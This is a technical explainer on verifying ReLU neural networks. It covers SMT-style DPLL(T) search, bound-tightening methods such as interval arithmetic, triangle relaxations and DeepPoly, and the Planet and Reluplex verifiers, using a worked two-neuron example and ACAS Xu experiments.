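# Neural network verifiers that combine bound tightening with SMT-style search

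## How a ReLU network becomes a search problem, and what bounds do for the search

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input in the set on which the network breaks it. A typical requirement is robustness. For example, changing the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by at most 0.1 must not change how the network classifies it. There are far too many such images to run one by one, so testing can only sample them. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verification proves particular properties rather than overall correctness. These properties include robustness and the rule that a collision avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

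Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search over cases to decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. They accept a wide range of constraints and can produce proofs that an independent program can check. Numerical verifiers are fast, and they compute limits on the network's output by passing ranges of values through it layer by layer. Several tools combine the two methods by searching over cases and computing bounds on every neuron at each step, so that they can discard cases early. It is an open question how far these hybrids can keep the advantages of both.

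### The query and its encoding

A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which is linear on each side of zero. The neuron is in its active phase when x is positive and the output is x, and in its inactive phase when x is negative and the output is zero. An input of exactly zero fits both phases.

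A verification query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. The output constraints describe a violation of the requirement, so any solution is a counterexample. To check that an output never reaches 2.5, for example, one asks for a permitted input whose output is at least 2.5. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none does, so the requirement holds. A SAT answer is easier to trust because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, whereas UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many inputs.

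*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the query format used by both its verifier and Marabou, from which that verifier was derived. A query consists of linear equations A·x = 0 over a vector x of all the variables, a lower and an upper bound for each variable (l ≤ x ≤ u), and a set of ReLU constraints. Each neuron has an input variable and an output variable, related by a ReLU constraint.

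A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what matters:

- a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2
- p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)
- s = p + q, with x1 and x2 both in [−1, 1]

In the encoding, the weights become the equations x1 + x2 − a = 0, x1 − x2 − b = 0 and p + q − s = 0. The input range becomes bounds on x1 and x2, and the property "s ≥ 2.5" becomes a lower bound on s. Isac and colleagues add one more variable per ReLU, the output minus the input, which is never negative. This variable lets the search choose a phase by tightening a bound, without changing the equations. For the ReLU with input a and output p, setting the upper bound of p − a to zero makes it active, and setting the upper bound of p to zero makes it inactive.

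Without its ReLU constraints, the query would be a linear program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently even at large sizes. The ReLU constraints make it hard because each is an "or": either p = a and a ≥ 0, or p = 0 and a ≤ 0. Fixing every phase leaves a linear program. The small network has four combinations of phases. If both neurons are active, s = a + b = 2x1. If only a is active, s = x1 + x2; if only b is, s = x1 − x2; if neither is, s = 0. The true maximum of s across the four cases is 2.

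With n neurons there can be 2^n combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that a general SMT solver runs into this worst case when each ReLU is given as an explicit "or", so it can handle only very small networks. They also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time on every instance. Their test networks, prototypes for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, had 300 ReLUs each, so there could be 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations.

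However, the size of the search depends on the number of unstable neurons, those whose current bounds allow both phases. As Albarghouthi notes, if the bounds on a neuron's input lie entirely above or below zero, a linear equation can replace the ReLU, which removes its "or". A verifier can therefore avoid checking all 2^n combinations in two ways. It can organise the search to skip many combinations at once, and it can compute bounds that leave fewer neurons unstable or settle a subproblem before splitting it.

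### Searching over phases: DPLL(T)

SMT solvers had a well-developed way to organise a case search before anyone applied it to networks. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) sets out this architecture, called DPLL(T). DPLL is the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland procedure for Boolean formulas, and T stands for a theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers. A Boolean engine treats each arithmetic statement as an opaque true-or-false variable and picks a value for it. A theory solver then checks whether the theory allows that combination of values.

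Albarghouthi gives a small example in which x ≥ 10 must hold, along with either x < 0 or y ≥ 0. The Boolean engine allows "x ≥ 10" and "x < 0" to both be true. The theory solver rejects the pair, and the engine records a new rule that at least one must be false. On the next attempt, the engine sets "y ≥ 0" to true, and the theory solver returns x = 10, y = 0.

Such a rule is a conflict clause. (A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation, and a clause is an "or" of literals.) A clause that negates the entire current assignment would be valid but nearly useless, since it may contain thousands of literals and exclude only one combination. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore want the theory solver to supply a small explanation, a few literals that already contradict each other. They also gave a large role to theory propagation, in which the theory solver reports that the literals chosen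 so far force some other literal. Without it, the theory solver can only reject choices after the engine has made them. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026), a solver paper from outside the neural network field, still describes the interface in these terms. A theory solver must accept new literals, check consistency, backtrack and explain each conflict. Propagation is optional, but every propagated literal needs an explanation too.

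For a ReLU network the Boolean variables are the phases. Let A mean "a is active" and B mean "b is active". Take the small network with a slightly narrower input range, x2 ≥ −0.5, and the query s ≥ 1.25. One possible run begins like this:

1. *Decide ¬A.* Neuron a is inactive, so p = 0 and a ≤ 0.
2. *Propagate B.* Since s ≥ 1.25 and p = 0, q is at least 1.25, which is above zero, so b must be active. The reason is the clause A ∨ B.
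3. *Conflict.* Now b ≥ 1.25 and a ≤ 0, so b − a ≥ 1.25. But b − a = −2x2, which is at most 1. The conflict clause is A ∨ ¬B.

Line 2 is theory propagation, so the solver did not have to try b inactive. After line 3, the two clauses together force a to be active whatever the value of B, so the engine records the single literal A as a permanent rule and undoes the decision. With a active, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives s = 2, and the answer is SAT.

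A clause involving k of n unstable neurons excludes 2^(n−k) of the 2^n combinations for the rest of the search. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, found that the reasons for a conflict often involve relatively few neurons, so a learned clause can exclude many combinations in a large network.

Most network verifiers are not built this way. Isac and colleagues complain that they either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or keep the two so separate that little information passes between them. The more common design is branch and bound, which splits the problem in two, computes a bound on the output in each part, discards any part whose bound rules out a violation, and splits the rest again. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that the early SMT-based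 tools also fit this description, with the phase choice as the split and a relaxed linear problem providing the bound. Clause learning can therefore be added to branch and bound, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). The method keeps conflict clauses from earlier, related queries in a SAT solver (a solver for Boolean formulas) and calls the solver at every node of an otherwise ordinary branch-and-bound search, after the bounding step.

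### Three ways to bound a neuron

Interval arithmetic gives the bounds that take the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the intervals of the layer before. For the small network, a and b both lie in [−2, 2], p and q in [0, 2], and s in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic does not track the relations between neurons. p reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, and q only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if one input could produce both. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

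Keeping the relations requires a linear relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that contains the true graph of the function. Ehlers used one for ReLUs that has become standard. Let c be the neuron's input, with bounds l < 0 < u, and d its output. Then:

d ≥ 0,  d ≥ c,  d ≤ u·(c − l) / (u − l)

The last inequality is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and the three inequalities together enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the ReLU itself. For a in [−2, 2] the upper edge is p ≤ 0.5a + 1, and for b it is q ≤ 0.5b + 1. Replacing the ReLUs with triangles turns the whole query into a linear program, in which the maximum of s is 3. The slack is visible at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, one of the points that reach this maximum. Both a and b equal 1 there, and the triangles allow p = q = 1.5, while the real network has p = q = 1.

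Narrower bounds l and u give a smaller triangle, and the relaxation becomes exact once the interval no longer straddles zero. Better bounds on early layers therefore improve the bounds and relaxations of later layers. Ehlers minimised and maximised every neuron over the linear program to get new bounds, built a tighter program from them, and repeated the process. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron.

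DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), avoids the linear programs. It gives each neuron a numerical interval, plus one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. CROWN is an equivalent method. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the upper edge of the triangle, and the lower bound is either d ≥ 0 or d ≥ c. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses d ≥ 0 when the interval extends further below zero than above it, and d ≥ c otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

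To bound a neuron, DeepPoly writes it as a linear expression over the previous layer and replaces each term by that neuron's own linear bound, and so on backwards until only inputs are left. This is back-substitution. The sign of the coefficient picks the bound: for a lower limit, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) states the rule, a term with a non-negative weight takes the lower bound and one with a negative weight the upper bound. For an upper limit it is the other way round. In the small network both weights are positive, so:

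s = p + q ≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5(a + b) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The terms in x2 cancel, which cannot happen with interval arithmetic, and the resulting bound equals the linear program's. Zhong and colleagues work through the same two layers as part of a longer example and get the same bound.

The two methods can give different bounds. Suppose the output were p − q, whose true maximum is 2. The triangle program gives exactly 2, because it can use p ≤ 0.5a + 1 and q ≥ 0 together. DeepPoly has already fixed q ≥ b as its lower bound for q, so full back-substitution gives −0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1, which can reach 3. The gap is smaller in practice, because the tool also evaluates the expression at each intermediate layer and keeps the tightest bound, which here is 2, from p ≤ 2 and q ≥ 0. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate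 way of solving the same kind of linear program. It is weaker than an exact solution, but it consists of matrix operations, which run efficiently on graphics processors.

Computing these bounds still takes O(n²·N³) time for a network with n layers of at most N neurons each, according to Zhong and colleagues, because every layer starts its own pass back to the input. On their machine, the CPU-only version of DeepPoly needed around 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. That is far too slow for a search that computes such bounds at thousands of nodes, so much later work tries to compute bounds faster and reuse old ones.

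### The same network, with and without splits

The first query asks whether s ≥ 3.5 is possible over the full input range. DeepPoly gives s an upper bound of 3, so the answer is UNSAT without any splitting. Interval bounds allow s to reach 4, so they cannot rule the query out, even with splitting. When both neurons are fixed as active, intervals still allow a = 2 and b = 2, which gives s = 4, and there is no phase left to split on.

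The query s ≥ 2.5 is harder, because 3 is not below 2.5. Suppose the verifier computes bounds in the forward direction only, from the inputs to the output, and splits on a and then on b:

| Phases fixed so far | s equals | Upper limit from intervals | Upper limit from DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | p + q | 4 | 3 |
| a inactive | q | 2 | 2 |
| a active | a + q | 4 | 3 |
| a active, b inactive | a | 2 | 2 |
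| both active | a + b | 4 | 2 |

When a is inactive, s is at most 2, so that case closes without a split on b. The case where a is active stays open because DeepPoly gives only s ≤ a + 0.5b + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which is 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, and the triangle program gives no tighter bound even with a ≥ 0 added. Recomputing the bounds on b does not help, since b can still take any value from −2 to 2 when a ≥ 0. The search must therefore split on b, and the tree ends in three leaves instead of the four that a plain enumeration of phases would visit: a inactive; a active and b inactive; both active.

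In the last leaf, both ReLUs are linear, so no relaxation is left and the query is an ordinary linear program. Interval arithmetic still fails because it only bounds a + b by 4, but substitution succeeds because it gives a + b = 2x1 ≤ 2. A verifier that relied on intervals alone would have no phases left to fix and could only continue by splitting the input range. A search over phases therefore needs linear reasoning at its leaves to be complete, which means always reaching SAT or UNSAT given enough time and exact arithmetic.

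The number three assumes that the verifier uses only forward bounds. If it also uses the query itself, then s ≥ 2.5 and p ≤ 2 imply q ≥ 0.5, so b is active, and by the same argument so is a. Both phases are then fixed before any decision, and the equation s = 2x1 settles the query without a split. For this reason, Ehlers includes the specification when tightening bounds. In DPLL(T) terms, this is theory propagation at the root of the search, and a verifier performs it by tightening bounds.

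### What the extra work buys

Stronger bounds reduce the number of nodes in the search but take longer to compute at each one, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. Bunel and colleagues measured both on CPUs in 2017. On a sample of ACAS Xu properties, Ehlers's tool Planet took 0.0015 seconds per node. A variant by Bunel and colleagues with the same kind of split and the same triangle relaxation rebuilt all its bounds at every node and took 1.69 seconds, over a thousand times as long. It still did significantly better than Planet on the ACAS Xu networks, but it was much slower than the other methods on a set of problems with a shallower network. Their best variant, which split on inputs instead of phases, settled 98.4% of the 188 ACAS Xu properties with an hour for each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% with two hours for each. The tools differed in programming language and linear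 solver, so the times per node are only a rough guide, but on the deep networks the reduction in nodes more than made up for the extra time at each one.

A verifier that produces proofs must get its bounds right and also record why they are right, in enough detail for a separate checker. Isac and colleagues explain the need for such proofs, noting that even leading verifiers occasionally return wrong answers and that floating-point arithmetic can undermine the soundness of many tools. Marabou's proof of an UNSAT answer is a tree that mirrors the case splits. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combines the linear constraints into an evident contradiction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tree's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Good bounds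 therefore shorten proofs as well as searches, provided that they can be justified step by step.

Constraint-based tools do not have a clear-cut advantage in expressiveness over bounding methods. Marabou, a constraint-based tool, accepts arbitrary linear properties over a network, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the report of a yearly contest between verifiers. A bounding method needs a single output whose sign decides whether the property holds, but Bunel and colleagues showed that a few extra layers can bring any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into that form. With a constraint-based tool, users can state such a condition directly, without changing the network.

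Hybrids remain in use. NeuralSAT, which uses a DPLL(T) design with bound computation as its theory solver, entered every regular-track benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). One can measure the tradeoff in such designs by weighing the share of UNSAT answers that come with a proof an independent checker accepts, and the range of queries a tool takes unmodified, against throughput. Throughput is the number of subproblems or queries the tool settles in a given time on given hardware.

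## Planet (2017): a linear relaxation inside a SAT solver

Planet, which Ehlers published in 2017, looks for contradictions while most phases are still undecided. It combines MiniSat, an open-source SAT solver, with GLPK, a free linear programming library. MiniSat chooses the phases, and before each choice GLPK checks whether the phases fixed so far are possible in a linear relaxation of the whole network.

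Planet also accepts max-pooling nodes, which are common in image classifiers and output the largest of several inputs. Such a node has one phase for each input that could be the largest.

### Building the relaxation

Planet starts with interval bounds, which it uses to build an initial triangle relaxation of every ReLU. It then tightens the bounds in repeated rounds of linear programs whose constraints include the specification. The rounds stop when the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total. On very large networks, they also stop after 5,000 updates, provided that every neuron has been updated at least three times.

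Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a stricter layer-by-layer version. To bound the neurons of one layer, it uses only the constraints of the layers before it, and the results supply the triangles for the next. The program is smaller, but a condition on the output cannot narrow the early layers. In Ehlers's version it can, and for the query s ≥ 2.5 on the small network this decides the matter:

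- *Round 1.* Intervals put a and b in [−2, 2], so the upper edges are p ≤ 0.5a + 1 and q ≤ 0.5b + 1. Together they give s ≤ x1 + 2. Since s must be at least 2.5, x1 is at least 0.5, and neither a nor b can fall below −0.5.
- *Round 2.* With a and b in [−0.5, 2], the upper edges become p ≤ 0.8a + 0.4 and q ≤ 0.8b + 0.4. Now s ≤ 0.8(a + b) + 0.8 = 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The program has no solution.

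Planet therefore answers UNSAT before MiniSat has made a single decision, whereas the search with forward bounds needed three leaves.

Planet's bounds take a long time to compute on larger networks. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) compared them with a faster method, which carries exact linear expressions through the stable neurons and uses intervals at the unstable ones. The test network classified handwritten digits and had six hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. Any pixel with a brightness of at least 0.4 could increase to as much as 1. For one image, Planet's bounds settled the phases of 493 of the 600 neurons, and the faster method's bounds settled 236. On another image, each method was used to search for the largest change it could verify. Planet's bounds proved robustness for a wider range of changes but took 1,297 seconds, compared with 90 for the faster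 method. On a network with 1,800 hidden neurons, Planet did not finish within an hour.

### The search loop

Planet gives each ReLU two Boolean variables, one per phase, with clauses that make exactly one of them true. The search then repeats four steps:

1. MiniSat works out what the current clauses imply. Where they conflict, it backtracks and learns a clause.
2. Planet passes intervals through the network with the chosen phases in force. If they rule out one phase of a neuron, the other becomes a new literal, and step 1 runs again.
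3. When steps 1 and 2 yield nothing more, GLPK checks the linear program, in which exact constraints have replaced the triangles of all neurons with a fixed phase. If the program is infeasible, Planet adds a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
4. If the program is feasible and every phase is fixed, the answer is SAT. Otherwise MiniSat picks another variable and sets it to true.

In DPLL(T) terms, step 2 is theory propagation and step 3 is the theory check. The interval pass comes first because it takes time linear in the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program. An infeasible relaxation proves that the real network has no solution under the chosen phases, but a feasible one is inconclusive until every phase is fixed. At that point no triangles are left and the linear program is exact.

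Planet also uses the solutions from feasible checks. GLPK minimises the sum of the outputs of all ReLUs whose phase is still open, which pushes each output down towards its true value. Often, many of the neurons then satisfy their ReLU exactly. Planet stores the phases of those neurons as compatible with the current choices, so it can skip the linear program if MiniSat later picks them.

If the same minimum is above zero, at least one open neuron must be active, and Planet can learn this as a new clause. If the refinement had not already established that s ≥ 2.5, the first check would have shown that p + q is at least 2.5, and Planet would have learned A ∨ B, meaning that a or b is active. When some phases are already fixed, the clause also contains their negations, because the conclusion depends on those phases.

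### From an infeasible program to a short clause

When the linear program is infeasible, the simplest clause negates every phase fixed so far. Planet shortens this clause by elastic filtering, a linear programming technique from 1991. Each phase constraint gets a slack variable, a non-negative amount by which a solution may break it, and GLPK minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. Planet then removes the slack variable with the largest value and solves again, repeating this until the program is infeasible. Only the phases whose slack variables were removed go into the clause, because their constraints are enough to make the program infeasible.

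Suppose Planet had skipped both the refinement and the interval pass, and MiniSat had set b active and then a inactive. The linear program for s ≥ 2.5 is infeasible. The simplest clause to learn negates both choices, giving A ∨ ¬B, but elastic filtering finds a shorter one. It relaxes a's constraints to p ≤ t and a ≤ t, and b's constraint to q ≤ b + r. Since q cannot exceed 2, p must be at least 0.5, and so must t. The input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 reaches t = 0.5 with r = 0. All the slack is on a, so Planet restores a's original constraints by setting t = 0, and the next program is infeasible for any r. The learned clause is therefore A alone, which also excludes the case where both neurons are inactive.

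This took two extra linear programs. In general a clause with k phases takes k + 1, and Planet spends most of its time on linear programs. The filter never removes a constraint that it has made strict, so the clause can still contain an unnecessary phase. SMT solvers usually have faster ways to find a contradictory subset, but Ehlers judged them less suitable here because so many of the relaxation's constraints do not depend on any phase. PICID later derived its clauses from proofs. The filter is easy to reuse, and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also suggests it for Reluplex.

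Planet's clauses are only as reliable as its linear solver, GLPK, which uses floating-point arithmetic. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* warns that such solvers can declare a feasible program infeasible. In Planet, such an error would produce an incorrect clause, which could exclude a counterexample for the rest of the search. Planet returns UNSAT without a certificate that might expose the mistake. Ehlers applied a margin of 0.0001 when comparing values and saw no disagreement with Yices, an SMT solver that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

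### Ehlers's experiments

The first test network predicted from six numbers whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. It had 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs, including the two outputs. For each of 100 cases, Ehlers searched for the largest change to the inputs that left the prediction the same, which produced 500 queries in total. Yices and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding of the network. When Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to the encoding, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, but Yices was still slower.

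Much of the gain therefore came from the relaxation, which is useful even without Planet's search. That search is harder to compare with Gurobi's, because Gurobi is far more heavily optimised than GLPK.

The second network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 95.05% accuracy. Ehlers had to simplify a standard design, LeNet, because a single linear program on the original took more than 30 minutes. The simplified version had 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, which gives 16^48 · 2^18 = 2^210 combinations of phases (the paper mistakenly prints 2^162).

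| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An image that scores at least 20 higher as a "2" than as any other digit | exists | 4 min 25 s |
| The same, at least 30 higher | exists | 32 min 35 s |
| The same, at least 35 higher | none found | 4 h limit |
| The same, at least 50 higher | impossible | 4 min 41 s |
| A given "3" becomes a "4" when pixels change by up to 8% | impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| The same, up to 12% | undecided | 4 h limit |
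| The same "3" becomes a "4" under smooth noise | impossible | 9 min 2 s |

Planet took minutes to settle the queries with a clear answer, but timed out near the point where the answer changes. In the 12% case it learned long clauses, which each exclude only a small part of the search space. For the last query, Ehlers let individual pixels change a lot but required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5% of the colour range. Planet accepts such linear constraints between inputs as part of the query. A specification that only gives each pixel its own range cannot express them.

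### Planet as branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues argued in 2017 that tools like Planet were already doing branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues worked this out in detail in a 2019 article. In their scheme, a verifier consists of a rule for picking the next subproblem, a rule for splitting it and a method for bounding it. Planet splits on a phase and computes bounds with the triangle program. Reluplex, which searches with a modified simplex algorithm, splits in the same way but uses a looser relaxation, with the flat upper edge d ≤ u in place of the sloping one. On the small network, this looser relaxation gives an upper bound of 4 on s, compared with 3 for the triangle program.

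Ehlers relied on MiniSat's general-purpose heuristic, which does not use the network's weights, to decide which phase Planet splits on. Bunel and colleagues write, less precisely, that Planet has no heuristic for this decision.

The scheme let them change parts of a verifier and compare the results. They measured how many properties each tool settled within a given time on one processor core, usually with a limit of two hours. Planet keeps the triangles it built at the start, apart from those of neurons that the search has fixed. Their variant reluBaB, which rebuilds all its bounds at every node, beat Planet on the deep ACAS Xu networks but not on Ehlers's 500 collision queries. Most tools finished those queries within about ten seconds, and reluBaB was much slower.

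The difference in linear solvers may have favoured the new methods, which used Gurobi, while Planet and Reluplex still used the potentially slower GLPK.

Bunel and colleagues also tested larger image classifiers, two convolutional networks for MNIST digits, the smaller with 1,226 ReLUs. They first tried properties that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB settled none of them in that time. The best of the new methods, BaBSR, used looser bounds than reluBaB but chose the split that it estimated would most improve the bound on the output. On these networks, choosing splits well helped more than tight bounds or Planet's clauses.

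A mixed-integer solver did best on another set of small artificial networks, in which neurons in the same layer were highly correlated. The solver used bounds from Planet's relaxation, much as Gurobi had in Ehlers's experiment.

### What clause learning adds

The branch-and-bound description covers nearly all of Planet except its learned clauses. In basic branch and bound, the verifier discards a subproblem only when its own bound rules out a violation. A learned clause lets the verifier discard a subproblem before computing its bound, because of a contradiction found elsewhere in the tree. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that Planet and Reluplex both use conflict analysis in addition to their relaxations, and Katz and colleagues list it among the details that were crucial to Reluplex's performance. However, Bunel and colleagues never test the same tool with and without clause learning,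 so their comparison doesn't measure how much the clauses contribute. reluBaB's success on ACAS Xu shows only that a verifier without learned clauses can beat one that has them if its bounds are better.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. They added a form of clause learning to α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds on graphics processors. Each unstable neuron has an indicator z, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. If a subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive turns out to be impossible, the method adds the inequality z1 + z3 ≥ 1, the arithmetic form of the clause "1 or 3 is active". Because the relaxation lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the inequality can also tighten bounds where the search has not yet split on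 either neuron, which a purely Boolean clause cannot do.

Zhou and colleagues found that clauses taken straight from the search tree do not help the rest of that tree. In the small network, suppose the search splits on b first and refutes the case where b is active and a is inactive. The full clause, A ∨ ¬B, is automatically true everywhere in the other half of the tree, because b is inactive there, whereas the shortened clause A prunes that half too. Full clauses are just as redundant in any other tree, since two separate branches always disagree on at least one split. Planet's clauses can therefore save work within a single tree only if elastic filtering shortens them. Zhou and colleagues also shorten their clauses, by dropping the splits that contributed least and computing extra bounds to check whether the subproblem is still impossible without them.

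The gains on large networks were modest. On two image benchmarks from the 2024 competition, the number of verified properties rose from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140. On a smaller image classifier, the share of images verified as robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%, though the average time also rose, from 6.4 to 17.8 seconds. Part of that improvement came from growing several search trees at the start and sharing the inequalities between them.

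Unshortened clauses can still be useful when the search starts again with a different tree. Ehlers notes that MiniSat keeps them when it restarts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* carries them over from one query to the next, which is sound as long as the later query allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier one excluded. This suits tasks that involve a series of nearly identical queries, such as finding the largest safe change to an image. The method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast when it was added to Marabou and tested on three such tasks.

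## Reluplex and the first Marabou (2017–2019): simplex search gains network-wide bounds

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in the same year as Planet, delays splitting for as long as possible. It searches for one assignment of values to all the variables, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have outputs that don't match their inputs, and corrects these one at a time. Many ReLUs don't matter for a given query, so the search never has to decide their phases. Reluplex extends simplex, an algorithm for linear constraints, and its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the procedure to convolutional networks.

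### Pivots, updates and repairs

Simplex works on a table of equations, called the tableau. For the small network it can start as:

a = x1 + x2,  b = x1 − x2,  s = p + q

(Reluplex adds an auxiliary variable to each equation, which makes no difference here.) A variable that stands alone on the left is basic, and its value follows from the variables on the right. Everything starts at zero, so the equations hold, but some variables may be outside their bounds. Simplex corrects them with two operations:

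- *Update:* change the value of a non-basic variable and recompute the basic variables that depend on it.
- *Pivot:* solve an equation for one of the variables on its right, which becomes basic, and substitute the result into the other equations. This never changes the set of solutions.

To change a basic variable, simplex first pivots it out of the left-hand side and then updates it. Reluplex uses the same two operations to repair a ReLU whose output does not match its input. Here is one possible run for the query s ≥ 1:

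| Action | x1 | x2 | a | b | p | q | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1 |
| swap s with p, set s to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | p is 1, but ReLU(a) is 0 |
| swap a with x1, set a to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | q is 0, but ReLU(b) is 1 |
| swap b with x2, set b to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with the input x1 = x2 = 0.5, and the search did not split on either neuron.

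Reluplex can repair a ReLU by changing its input to match its output, or its output to match its input. In the last step, it could have raised q to 1 instead. Because the first pivot turned the third equation into p = s − q, this would have lowered p to 0 and broken the ReLU repaired in the previous step. Repairs can keep undoing one another in this way, and they can never succeed when a query has no solution. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. It always brings variables back within their bounds before it repairs any ReLU.

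A branch of the search is UNSAT when a basic variable is outside its bounds and the other variables in its row have no room within their own bounds to move it closer.

A branch also fails when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Reluplex then identifies which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth was responsible, it undoes the last three at once without searching their alternatives.

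### Tightening a bound from one row

Each row of the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable. For a row x = Σ cⱼ·yⱼ, where yⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the rule is:

lower bound of x = Σ cⱼ·lⱼ (over cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼ·uⱼ (over cⱼ < 0)

upper bound of x = Σ cⱼ·uⱼ (over cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼ·lⱼ (over cⱼ < 0)

Reluplex keeps the new bound if it is tighter than the old one. For example, if the query is s ≥ 2.5 and q is at most 2, the row p = s − q gives p a lower bound of 1·2.5 + (−1)·2 = 0.5, so a must be active. The same calculation on the row q = s − p shows that b must also be active.

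Tightening bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers do it sparingly. Reluplex tightened the bounds on one variable after every pivot, and used all the rows of the tableau to tighten bounds once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues judged this well worth the time. They often found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

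Like interval arithmetic, the rule treats the variables in a row as independent. With both neurons active, pivoting can produce the row s = 2x1, which gives s ≤ 2 and refutes the query. But the tableau might instead contain s = a + b, and then the same rule gives only s ≤ 4. The bound depends on which variables are basic, and the search may need more pivots before it finds the contradiction.

Pivoting does not help while a and b are unstable. The equations for a and b contain only x1 and x2, and the equation for s contains only p and q. Only the ReLUs link the two groups, and they are not rows in the tableau. The rule can pass limits such as p ≤ 2 across a ReLU, but it loses the dependence of p and q on the same inputs. Without the query's lower bound on s, it can do no better than s ≤ 4, the same bound that interval arithmetic gives. In a deeper network, each layer's ranges are computed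 from the loose ranges of the layer before and become looser still, so more neurons appear unstable than actually are.

### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

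Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. A separate network covers each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

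The first experiment compared Reluplex with general solvers on two of the networks. Each of the eight queries tested whether some output could reach a given value. With four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Gurobi's logs showed that it was quick when it needed no case split and timed out otherwise. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Every query was satisfiable, so the experiment measured how fast the tools find solutions, which a method based on repairing assignments should do well.

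The main experiment covered ten safety requirements, most of which hold. These are seven of them:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
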